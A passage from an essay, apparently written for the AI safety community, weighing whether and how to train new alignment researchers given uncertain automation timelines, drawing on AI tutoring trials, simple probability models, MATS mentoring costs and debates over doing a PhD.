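| Trial | Students | Length | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 at Harvard | Two lessons | The same students in an active-learning class | +0.63 |
| Google | 1,763 in secondary schools | Eight weeks | Lessons without Gemini | +0.26 |
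| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | Full terms, over three semesters | Classes that got their AI tools a term later | +0.26 by class, +0.32 by student |
| Oreopoulos and Low | 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Two years | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 at one university | One semester | Classes without the assistant | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

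The tutor probably didn't cause the loss in the last row. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had only one session. If the whole loss came from the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. The tutor might have affected other students indirectly, for example by changing how instructors taught. But there were only 30 instructors, so the loss may instead reflect other differences between those who got the tutor and those who didn't. Only two of the instructors with the tutor ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one.

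The Tennessee result is also hard to interpret because students made little use of the AI tutor, Khanmigo. Nearly all of them tried it, but they used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. They gained about as much as students do from Khan Academy without AI, so the tutor may have added nothing. This is weak evidence about research fellows, who have far more reason to ask for help than a child in a remedial class.

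The trial by Li and colleagues is the most relevant to newcomers. Its courses included machine learning, statistics and optimisation, and students took their exams without AI. Instructors built practice tools, tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, and simulated clients for students to interview. Li and colleagues could not tell which of these worked. The student-level gain could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59.

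None of these effects converts reliably into time saved, which is what matters for the training lag. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the research nonprofit Accelerate equated 0.11 standard deviations in middle-school mathematics with about three months of extra learning. At that rate, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would equal about seven months. But *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates the 0.26 gain in Sierra Leone with over a year of typical progress. The same gain equals more months of learning where students usually learn slowly.

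### Trials in which AI could do the work

Shen and Tamkin ran the trial that most resembles a new research engineer's work. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write a complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

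The programmers with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. They also weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. Finding errors is also much of the work of checking an agent's code.

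The trial was short, and Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible. Someone who used Trio for a month might catch up. But Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with today's coding agents, because people can hand over a task without working out what to ask.

An ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI spent 12% less time writing than the others and 10% more time reading and searching for information. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI, and about 76% of that gain remained a week later.

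Most of the difference between these two results probably comes from what people asked the AI to do. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 57% of the students with access asked for explanations and 31% asked for a draft. Students who mainly had AI explain things kept their gains through the week and tended to write better essays later without AI. Students who mainly had AI write for them produced somewhat better essays at first, but that improvement disappeared once they had to write alone.

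### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had AI and found six ways of using it.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
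| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The programmers who asked AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it do all the work, but scored far higher. Those who had AI do their debugging were the slowest and learned the least.

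These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. The more capable or curious ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The same may be true of the students in Contractor and Reyes's trial who asked for explanations.

Two other trials avoid this problem because the researchers randomly assigned how each participant would use AI. Bastani and colleagues gave some students a version of GPT-4 that offered hints, written with teachers' help, instead of solutions. These students did 127% better than the control group during practice, and the safeguards largely prevented the later loss. However, they did not clearly learn more than students without AI.

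The other trial, described in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, took place in an econometrics course in Chile. Before the final exam, some students got three emails on how to use the course's chatbot. The emails suggested prompts asking it to go step by step, set practice questions and point out mistakes in the student's reasoning. The guidance raised exam performance by 0.22 standard deviations, with most of the gain on open-response questions. Sending three emails costs almost nothing, so fellowships could try something similar.

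The benefit of AI help also seems to depend on what students do after a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a 2026 experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, in which AI help added value only when students had to turn their mistakes into further practice.

People tend to learn more when AI explains things or gives them practice, and less when it does the work they were meant to learn from. But the two programmers with the highest average score let AI write all the code, then worked to understand it. Similarly, after an agent writes a training script, a research fellow could explain what each part does and list the ways its result could be misleading, then ask the agent to check the list.

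### From courses to research training

These results apply best to the earliest part of research training. Learning how transformers work is much like taking one of Li and colleagues' courses, because the answers are established, the AI has plenty of explanations to draw on, and exercises show whether the learner has understood. Newcomers to safety research are also likely to use a tutor well, because fellowships choose strong applicants, and stronger students tended to gain more both in Sierra Leone and in Contractor and Reyes's trial.

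A reasonable guess is that someone who uses AI well needs about a third fewer hours to learn the prerequisites, although no trial has measured this. The software engineer in the earlier example needed 500 to 1,000 hours of study before a fellowship, so they would save one to two months of full-time study. The first-year student, at ten hours a week, would save five to nine months. The wait for a place would be no shorter for either of them, so an engineer who finishes two months early but still misses the same application deadline gains nothing unless they find a mentor in the meantime.

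There is much less evidence about learning once the fellowship begins. Surgery is a closer comparison than a physics course, because surgeons also learn by working under an expert. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of research on simulated surgery, combined four studies with 268 participants. Expert raters scored participants taught by AI slightly higher than those taught by experts, but the reviewers had low certainty in the result. Simulated surgery also differs from choosing a research question because it has an accepted technique, and trainees find out at once whether they followed it.

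### Whether AI agents shorten the feedback loop

If agents run experiments faster, a newcomer sees how more projects turn out each year and might develop research taste sooner. This possibility is the best reason to think AI could shorten the slow part of the training lag as well as the early part.

The size of the gain depends on how much of a project agents can speed up. Suppose a project takes 24 weeks: two to choose a question, sixteen to write code and run experiments, and six to interpret the results and write them up. If agents cut the sixteen weeks to four, the project takes twelve weeks and the newcomer can finish twice as many projects. Even if agents did that part instantly, the other eight weeks would remain, so the newcomer could finish at most three times as many as without agents.

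The newcomer also has to keep learning from each project:

learning per month = projects finished per month × what the newcomer learns from each

A newcomer who finishes twice as many projects with an AI agent but learns half as much from each learns no more overall. This could easily happen if the agent fixes every error before the newcomer sees it.

No trial appears to have tested this hypothesis, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Kestin and colleagues attribute much of their students' gain to getting personal feedback whenever they needed it. Contractor and Reyes cite the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as evidence that people can learn on the job from AI. But they also cite signs that endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, lost skill after using AI routinely. Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers is also evidence against the hypothesis,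 since those who met fewer errors learned less.

Newcomers may also learn the wrong lesson from a fast result. In April 2026, Anthropic's agents found a training method whose gains vanished when the company tried it in production. A newcomer who had run that experiment and gone straight to the next one would have concluded that the method worked. Agents can quickly show whether a score went up, but they are much less able to speed up the discovery that the score measured the wrong thing, which may have to wait until someone tries the method on a larger model or another team builds on it.

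AI agents also give the fastest feedback on the work that they are likely to take over first. A newcomer could read each method proposed by agents like those of Chen and colleagues, predict its score and then check. This would give them more practice in a week than most researchers used to get in a year, and they would probably become better at judging fixes for faults that already have benchmarks. But AI already does that well, and the newcomer would get much less practice at noticing a new fault or deciding how to measure it.

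A fellowship could test the hypothesis by giving half its fellows, chosen at random, enough agents and computing power to run many more experiments than the rest. At the end, all the fellows would rank a set of proposed research projects without AI, and the organisers would compare their rankings with how the projects had turned out. With 126 fellows, the number MATS accepted for summer 2026, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, but would probably miss one of 0.26. The organisers would have to supervise the final test, because in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25% to 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

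## Is it worth training people when the date of automation is uncertain?

The value of training a new researcher depends on how likely each possible automation date is. A recruit who needs two years of training gets no productive years if automation comes next year and eight if it comes in ten years. Someone who knew the date could subtract the training time from the time left, but anyone else has to average the result over the possible dates, weighting each by its probability.

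### From a date to a probability

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, worked through the case of a six-year delay. In January 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus had a median date of July 2027 for AGI, but they gave only a 7% chance to its arriving in 2027. They gave a 41% chance to dates after January 2029, when the six years would end, and a 9% chance that AGI by their definition already existed.

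Lawsen then assumed that work done after AGI is worth nothing. Leaving out the 9%, the chance of being ready in time was 41/91, or 45%, so a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value. The delay would still be worthwhile if it made the person more than about 2.2 times as effective (91/41). The forecast is now out of date, and Lawsen did not trust it even at the time. Lawsen argued that doubts about a forecast should spread the probability more widely over early and late dates, which makes planning around the median even less sensible.

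Toby Ord, whose 2014 reasoning favoured early recruitment, made a similar calculation about writing a book in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). A book takes about five years to have much effect, including planning, writing and finding readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He lists training promising students in AI safety among other projects that take years to produce results. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains their best option about half the time after considering them.

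Ord's 80% does not apply to every recruit, because his forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. Someone training to run alignment experiments has less time before AI can do much of the work. If there is a 50% chance that agents will do more than half of it by the end of 2028, and a 15% chance that they won't until after 2033, the chance that it happens within five years is roughly 75% to 80%. Five years of training for that work would then keep only 20% to 25% of its value.

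Both calculations also measure only whether a project finishes in time. That suits a book, which does much of its good soon after it comes out, but a researcher does good over many years. If AGI had been due in January 2030, someone who started work in January 2023 would have had seven years before it arrived and someone who started six years later would have had one, but Lawsen's calculation counts both as ready in time.

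### A model of the training lag

A simple model can count the years as well. Assume that the chance of automation is the same every year until it happens, and that the median date is m years away. The chance that automation has not yet happened then halves every m years. A recruit with a training lag of L years is ready in time with probability

2^(−L/m)

With a median of four years and a lag of two, this is 2^(−0.5), or 71%.

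Under the same assumption, the average wait for automation is m/ln 2 years, which is 5.8 years when m is 4. A recruit who becomes ready before automation faces the same average wait from that day on, because the yearly chance has not changed. So

expected productive years = (m/ln 2) × 2^(−L/m)

which gives 5.8 × 0.71, or about 4.1 years. About one of those years comes from the chance that automation takes more than ten years. Few people can plan a career that far ahead, and many will have left the field by then, so it is more cautious to count only the next ten years:

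expected productive years = (m/ln 2) × (2^(−L/m) − 2^(−10/m))

The table gives the chance of being ready in time, followed by the expected productive years in the next ten.

| Median time to automation | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18%, 0.4 years | 50%, 1.4 years | 84%, 2.3 years |
| 4 years | 42%, 1.4 years | 71%, 3.1 years | 92%, 4.3 years |
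| 12 years | 75%, 3.3 years | 89%, 5.7 years | 97%, 7.1 years |

The lags roughly match those of a first-year student who waits for a full-time post, a software engineer who learns slowly or has to apply twice, and an experienced machine-learning engineer who changes field. Each median also matches a forecast. Two years from now is the middle date given earlier for agents doing more than half of empirical alignment research. According to Forethought's essay, Kokotajlo's current median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, about four years away. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, about twelve years away.

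Which row applies to a recruit depends on the work they are training for. The top row applies to someone who will run experiments. The bottom row might apply to someone who will decide which dangers to study, if that work keeps its value until AI transforms the world.

The model's crudest assumption is that the chance of automation is the same each year until it happens. With a two-year median, the model gives a 16% chance of automation by mid-2027, close to the 15% in the earlier forecast. But it gives only a 9% chance that automation takes more than seven years, compared with 15% in the earlier forecast. The difference is larger for Kokotajlo, who puts about a 10% chance on dates after 2050, while the model with a four-year median gives those dates less than 2%. The model therefore somewhat underestimates the value of slow training.

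Someone who cannot choose between two rows can average them. With equal weight on medians of two and twelve years, the student with a five-year lag can expect about 1.8 productive years, and nearly 90% of that comes from the twelve-year case. A student who trains for that long should therefore prepare mainly for late automation. Ord advises people planning for that case to rely less on the details of today's world, since the leading companies and the main AI techniques may both be different by 2035. A course on the quirks of 2026 models would suit this student poorly, though it might suit the experienced engineer.

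The model also assumes that everyone who starts training finishes it, that a trainee produces nothing of value before then, that each productive year is worth the same, and that automation removes all the value of human work at once. None of these assumptions is true, and they do not all bias the estimated value of training in the same direction.

### Whether faster training makes up for faster AI

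AI could shorten training as well as the time left. The model makes it possible to compare the two effects.

Cutting the lag from two years to six months raises expected productive time by 73% if the median time to automation is two years, by 40% if it is four, and by 24% if it is twelve. Although the percentage gain is largest when automation is close, the absolute gain is slightly larger when automation is far off, because the months saved are more likely to come before automation. The gain is about 1.4 years with a twelve-year median, compared with 1.0 with a two-year median.

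If AI progress halves both the lag and the median time to automation, the recruit's chance of being ready stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio L/m, but the recruit has half as long to work afterwards. Without the ten-year limit, a two-year lag and a four-year median give 4.1 productive years, and a one-year lag and a two-year median give 2.0.

Even eliminating training would not make up for halving the median from four years to two. A recruit who needed no training could expect only 2.9 productive years, compared with 4.1 for one who trained for two years under the four-year median. If the date were known, cutting two years from both the training time and the time left would not change the recruit's productive years. When the date is uncertain, halving the median also removes most of the chance of a long career, and starting sooner does not restore it.

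The savings that seem realistic today are much smaller than the losses. By the earlier estimate, good use of AI might save a software engineer one to two months of study before a fellowship. For an engineer with an 18-month lag and a two-year median, saving six weeks adds about four weeks of expected productive time. Moving the median from four years to two reduces that time by about 1.8 years. The student might save seven months of part-time study, which would add about six weeks with a two-year median or three months with a four-year one, assuming the student starts research once ready instead of waiting to graduate.

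The counterpoint is stronger if we measure research output instead of productive years. Kwa's central estimate was that AI had raised research output at Anthropic about 2.5-fold. A recruit with half as many productive years would still do more research if each year produced 2.5 times as much. But newcomers may well gain less than that, and only what a recruit adds to the agents' own work should count. If AI raises that amount, the counterpoint might hold despite the shorter career, but faster training won't help much if agents take over what the recruit would have added.

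### Whether early work is worth more than late work

A commenter replying to Lawsen objected that the 45% figure is based on a year of work being equally valuable whenever it is done. The commenter thought the AI safety community was growing by 40% or more a year, and would still be growing by 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrived if timelines were short. Because each person can add more in a smaller field, the commenter estimated that an extra year of labour now is worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years. This implies that the value of a year's work falls by an average of 10% to 21% annually.

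This effect reduces the value of slow training the most, proportionally. Suppose that each year's work is worth 15% more than the next year's and that the median time to automation is four years. Measured in years of work done today, a five-year training lag gives 0.5 productive years instead of 1.4, a two-year lag gives 1.6 instead of 3.1, and a six-month lag gives 2.6 instead of 4.3. Ord agrees that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, and thinks that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

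Lawsen replied that other effects work in the opposite direction. Researchers who work shortly before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. Research leads may also become more effective as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction. The second point is weaker now than in 2023, because leads can also direct AI agents.

In 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that early research on a specific danger would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it could easily address the wrong danger or duplicate what others would do anyway. Training has less of this problem, since a trained researcher can switch to whichever danger turns out to matter. But Ord was looking 25 to 35 years ahead. With a median forecast for automation of two to four years, researchers can already study systems closely related to the ones that worry them,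 so there is much less reason to put off research and train people instead.

Ord also counted training as self-improvement, which is worth doing early because it leaves more time to use the new abilities. He limited this category to lasting improvements that need little upkeep. Learning to write model-training scripts by hand probably qualified in 2014 but no longer does, because agents already write most such code. Learning to tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion may still qualify, so fellowships of the same length can differ considerably in value depending on what they teach.

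Some research has to happen in sequence, which is another reason to start early. The commenter on Lawsen's post argued that 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. Ord made a similar point using the example of a skyscraper, whose builders need to finish one storey before they start the next. He was less certain of this argument than of his others, and the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most. Where this argument applies, it favours people who can start now over people who need to train first.

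### When recruits recruit others

A recruit who brings more people into the field may do far more good than they would through their own research alone. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses two models to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Both models assume that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. The value of a little extra work is therefore roughly proportional to 1/x, where x is the total.

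One model counts only the direct value of research:

value of work for early AI / value of work for late AI = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × (total work if AI is late / total work if AI is early)

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so research aimed at early AI was about three times as valuable as research aimed at late AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

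In the other model, work today leads to more work later, so an effort that makes the field 1% larger keeps it 1% larger. Under this model, late scenarios came out about one and a half times as valuable as early ones. Cotton-Barratt considered both models too extreme and expected the truth to lie between them. The individual estimates also varied enough to reverse this result. The probabilities are now badly out of date, since "early" meant before 2035, but the contrast is still useful because research does the most good if AI comes early, while the effects of recruiting need time to multiply.

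In the growth model, a recruit can offset the effect of a more crowded field by bringing in other people. If the field grows by 15% a year, an extra hour of each person's work loses about 15% of its value a year. The two effects cancel if the number of people a recruit brings in, directly or indirectly, also grows by 15% a year. Most fellows probably recruit far fewer people than that, and each new person has to train too. With a two-year training lag, a person brought in by a recruit who has just finished training would be ready four years from now. The chance that this happens before automation is 25% if the median time to automation is two years, 50% if it is four years, and 79% if it is twelve years.

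Some recruits will do harm. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* worried that programmes also supply researchers who make AI more capable, which would bring the deadline closer. Another participant replied that eight MATS alumni work in safety for each one in capabilities, and thought that even one safety researcher per 100 capabilities researchers might be enough to break even, because safety has so many fewer people. That threshold is a personal judgment, and someone who expects dangerous AI within two years might set it much higher.

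### Work that keeps some value after automation

The model is harshest on slow learners because it gives them nothing after automation. The correction is simple if human work keeps a fraction v of its value:

total value = productive years + v × (10 − L − productive years)

Suppose v is one-fifth and the median is two years. The student with a five-year lag then gets the equivalent of 1.3 productive years instead of 0.4, and most of the total comes after automation. A recruit with a two-year lag gets 2.7 instead of 1.4, and one with a six-month lag gets 3.8 instead of 2.3. So the exact date of automation matters less to the student than whether anyone will want their work afterwards. That depends on which work they learn and on how the world changes. An average of one-fifth could mean that everyone keeps a little to do, or that a few people with good judgment keep most of the work.

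Unfinished research may also be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can direct future AI systems towards a problem. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about what to study. This is a good argument for letting experienced researchers write down questions they will not have time to answer. It is a weaker argument for training newcomers, because few of them can write an agenda that would improve on the AI's choice.

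### Who should plan for which dates

The value of training also depends on how much a person could achieve if automation came at a given time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this leverage and keeps it separate from the probability of each date. The note, which Forethought describes as rough, compares full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For work that lowers the risk of an AI takeover,

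leverage = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

Two people estimated that the future would be more valuable if the transition came in 2035 rather than 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%, mainly because a sudden transition in 2027 would be more likely to leave a handful of people in control. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

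Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should focus on short timelines. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because little time remains before 2027 to start projects or train new researchers. It also expects outreach to school and university students to be worth much less if automation comes by 2027.

Most trainees are in a position more like the funders'. A recruit who needs two years before contributing would have almost no leverage through research if automation came at the end of 2027. An experienced engineer who needs only a few months could still do something useful. The same programme might therefore reasonably prepare its engineers for current problems and its students for later ones.

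These estimates are weak evidence. Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the 2027 case look the most valuable. The estimates also don't account for how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035 should care more about that than about a 30% to 50% difference in the value of the future.

People disagree about how much a whole community should prioritize early dates. The commenter on Lawsen's post suggested that if timelines under ten years had a one-third probability, about 70% of people might work on those scenarios. Ord also recommends that governments and academics prepare more for early transformative AI, but he thinks people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly against it and may even be betting on it. He would like more of them to take on work that needs at least five years to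 produce results.

A possible objection to Ord is that overestimating the time until AGI is harder to correct than underestimating it. As Lawsen pointed out in the same exchange, people can still adjust if AGI turns out to be further away than they thought, but if they learn that timelines were short because AGI has arrived, they have no time left to change plans. A recruit could therefore learn something useful in the first six months and then continue training. They would lose little if automation came late, and they could contribute if it came early.

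If timelines are short, money is unlikely to be the limit. A commenter on Bergal's post expected donors at Anthropic to provide much more funding soon, which would leave the field short of good people and projects to spend it on. Forethought agrees that talent would be the bottleneck, and doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time left. On longer timelines, it expects funders to be able to hire many AIs as researchers without having to find and train each one. Trained people may therefore be scarce for only a few years, and slow training programmes could produce them too late to be of most value.

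### Recruiting someone or doing the research yourself

Bergal argued that recruiting one equally talented friend nearly doubles a person's lifetime impact, but the time the friend spends training reduces this gain. If the median time until automation is two years, an established researcher can expect 2.8 productive years in the next ten, and a friend who needs two years of training can expect 1.4. The friend therefore adds about half as much as the researcher's own work. With a twelve-year median, the friend adds 75% as much.

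Half is still a large return on a few conversations. Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours persuading people, with a one-in-ten chance of gaining one such recruit. At 1,800 working hours a year, the expected gain is about 240 hours. Persuading someone is worthwhile even if the median date of automation is near, provided it takes so little time and the recruit becomes as good as the researcher. Someone else then has to train the recruit, which takes much more time.

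*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who thinks that people doing direct work should spend a larger share of their time helping to build the field. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, who encourages his staff to take part. Their opinion deserves some weight because they would lose research time by acting on it. Redwood has also hired people who trained there through MATS, so it has had an unusually good chance to benefit from the people it mentors.

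### When a mentor's hours pay off

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. Fellows reported that their mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with each of them, with a median of two. These figures exclude time mentors spent choosing fellows or privately reading their work. But mentors also commonly said that fellows had helped them advance their own projects.

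According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows work 40 hours a week and can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. In recent groups, about 80% of those who applied for an extension got one. The example below covers a fellow's 12-week programme and a six-month extension. All quantities are in hours of a trained recruit's work. Apart from the fellow's hours, the inputs are illustrative.

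| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Mentor's time in the main programme | 60 hours (five a week) |
| Mentor's time in the extension | 78 hours (three a week) |
| Value of one mentor hour | 5 trained-recruit hours |
| Fellow's time | 1,520 hours (38 weeks) |
| Value of one fellow hour during training | 0.15 trained-recruit hours |
| Chance that the fellowship adds a researcher to the field | 20% |
| Working hours in a productive year | 1,800 |

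The 20% is much lower than the share of fellows who go on to safety work, because many would have done that work anyway. In the survey of the first four MATS programmes, 78% of alumni were doing alignment research. If a quarter of those researchers would not have been doing it without the fellowship, then about 20% of all alumni became researchers because of the fellowship.

Training pays when

value of the fellow's work during training + 20% × 1,800 × expected productive years > value of the mentor's time

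The mentor gives up 138 hours, worth 690 trained-recruit hours. The fellow's work during training is worth 228. Each expected productive year adds another 360, so the fellowship breaks even at about 1.3 years. The fellow finishes training after about nine months, which gives these results:

| Median time to automation | Expected productive years | Total gain in hours | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
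| 1 year | 0.9 | 540 | 690 |
| 2 years | 2.1 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 1,690 | 690 |
| 12 years | 6.9 | 2,700 | 690 |

On these inputs, the fellowship is worth the mentor's time unless the median time to automation is below about 16 months. But modest changes reverse the result for a two-year median: the fellowship is no longer worthwhile if the chance of adding a researcher is below 12%, or if an hour of the mentor's time is worth more than about seven hours of a trained recruit's. The second change could easily happen as experiments get cheaper. If agents let a mentor run twice as many projects but help a recruit much less, the value of a mentor hour could rise from five recruit hours to ten. The mentor's time would then be worth 1,380 recruit hours, and training would be worthwhile with a four-year median but not with a two-year one.

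The calculation leaves out the $19,200 stipend for the main programme and the cost of housing and computing, which a funder would have to compare with other uses of the money. The calculation also leaves out the value of doing research earlier, which would count against training the fellow because the mentor's research comes sooner, and any later recruits the fellow brings in, who would count in favour.

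A fellowship depends less on the date of automation if its fellows become useful sooner. If each hour of a fellow's work during training were worth 50% of a trained recruit's hour, instead of 15%, the fellow's work would make up for the mentor's time before the extension ended. Training would then be worthwhile even if automation came the following day. AI assistants might raise fellows' output that much on well-chosen projects, but only the part that agents could not have produced alone should count. Programmes could also save mentors time by having research managers take over some of their work. MATS already does this, and the median mentor in winter 2023–24 said it had saved them four productive hours, a small part of the 138.

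## Should a newcomer choose a PhD, a fellowship or a job now?

A PhD is the slowest of the three routes. Someone who applies this month will start around September 2027 and finish between 2031 and 2033. If the middle date given earlier is right, agents will be doing most of the experimental work in alignment by halfway through that student's second year. A fellow can start within months, and someone with the right skills can start a job as soon as an employer makes an offer.

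### What a PhD teaches

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, recommends a PhD to most people who want to become research leads. The post mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the alignment nonprofit FAR.AI. People learn to choose good research questions by trying their own ideas and hearing criticism from better researchers. A newcomer might spend six months testing an idea that an experienced professor could recognize as a dead end in one meeting. A PhD student can get this criticism every week, and has funding for three to five years, enough to try two or more risky agendas.

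Gleave thinks the alternatives usually teach this less well. Independent researchers choose their own questions but often have no mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every other week. Contributors at companies and nonprofits mostly carry out other people's ideas. But Gleave recommends that people who want to be contributors join a strong engineering team instead of doing a PhD. The case for a PhD therefore applies only to the minority of roles that involve setting a research direction.

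Gleave also concedes that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety. They learn to predict whether a project will work, but may need safety workshops or internships to learn whether it is worth doing. This is a serious gap, because judging which alignment questions matter is the part of the research that AI is likely to automate last.

### Whether a PhD is a delay

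PhD students do research during their degree, so not all of that time is lost. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen compares a PhD to an entry-level research job and cites Collin Burns, who produced a notable alignment paper in the second year of his PhD. A reader of Gleave's post, who had done a PhD in cognitive psychology, replied that this applies only to a PhD in AI safety, and guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes.

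Students can also leave early. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that it is "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD, and advises students to leave when something better comes along. But leaving may be hard, since it can upset a supervisor and feel like failure. Students on US-style programmes often spend much of their first year or two in classes, so someone who starts in September 2027 and leaves at the end of 2028 might have done little research.

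Another reader suggested that a PhD might triple the quality of someone's research, which would make up for having half as long to do it. The table uses the model from the previous section to test this for an engineer who could either contribute after six months or spend five years on a PhD first. It shows how many times more valuable each year after the PhD would have to be for the two choices to be equal over the next ten years.

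| Median time to automation | If research during the PhD counts for nothing | If it is worth half the contributor's work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 years | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 years | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

If training tripled the quality of a newcomer's research, it would be well worth the delay with a median forecast of twelve years until AI automates alignment research, but not with a median of two years. The tripling is a guess, and the actual gain would vary a lot between people.

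AI may not automate the engineer's two possible careers at the same time, though. If agents take over experiments in about two years but people still choose the questions for another decade, the contributor can expect 2.3 productive years and the research lead 3.3, even if the PhD doesn't improve the quality of the work. This is a better argument for a PhD than the tripling. It assumes that AI acquires judgment much more slowly than it learned to run experiments, and that the contributor does not learn judgment on the job.

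### Reasons to avoid one

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany. The author's objections include the length of a PhD, the toll on students' mental health, and the distance from companies that might use the research. Staff at a company hear about safety problems as they arise, while academics may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter.

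Academics also have less computing power and cannot inspect the internals of the most advanced closed models. The author calls the lack of computing power a medium-sized problem. A student can show that an idea works on a model with about 7 billion parameters and hope that someone with a larger budget scales it up, but the author regularly dropped ideas that needed more computing power. Chen and colleagues have since shown that agents can do much of this small-scale work, so the experiments most practical for students are also among the easiest to automate.

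A job at an AI company does not guarantee much better access to models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Applicants should ask which models a particular team can use.

Supervision varies even more. Some students get one meeting a week with a professor who is not an expert in their topic. A reader of Gleave and colleagues' post thought that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that almost any other job is better preparation than working under the wrong supervisor. Gleave disagreed, arguing that even students with an ordinary supervisor learn to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these missing from safety research by people without such training. These habits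 also help when checking an agent's results.

Many safety jobs do not require a PhD. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the people leading interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. One of Gleave's readers joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree after publishing machine-learning papers, but warned against generalising from such an unusual case. Another reader thought five years as a research engineer teaches research at least as well as most PhDs.

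Even so, a PhD may be the best offer a newcomer gets. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* acknowledges that good programmes are often easier to get into than safety organisations, and that several years of stable employment can solve visa problems. It also points out that a PhD student may add a person to the field by taking a place from someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that hires a newcomer would probably have hired another safety researcher otherwise. One reader called a PhD the easiest research funding to get for someone who doesn't already have a PhD.

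### Which arguments have aged

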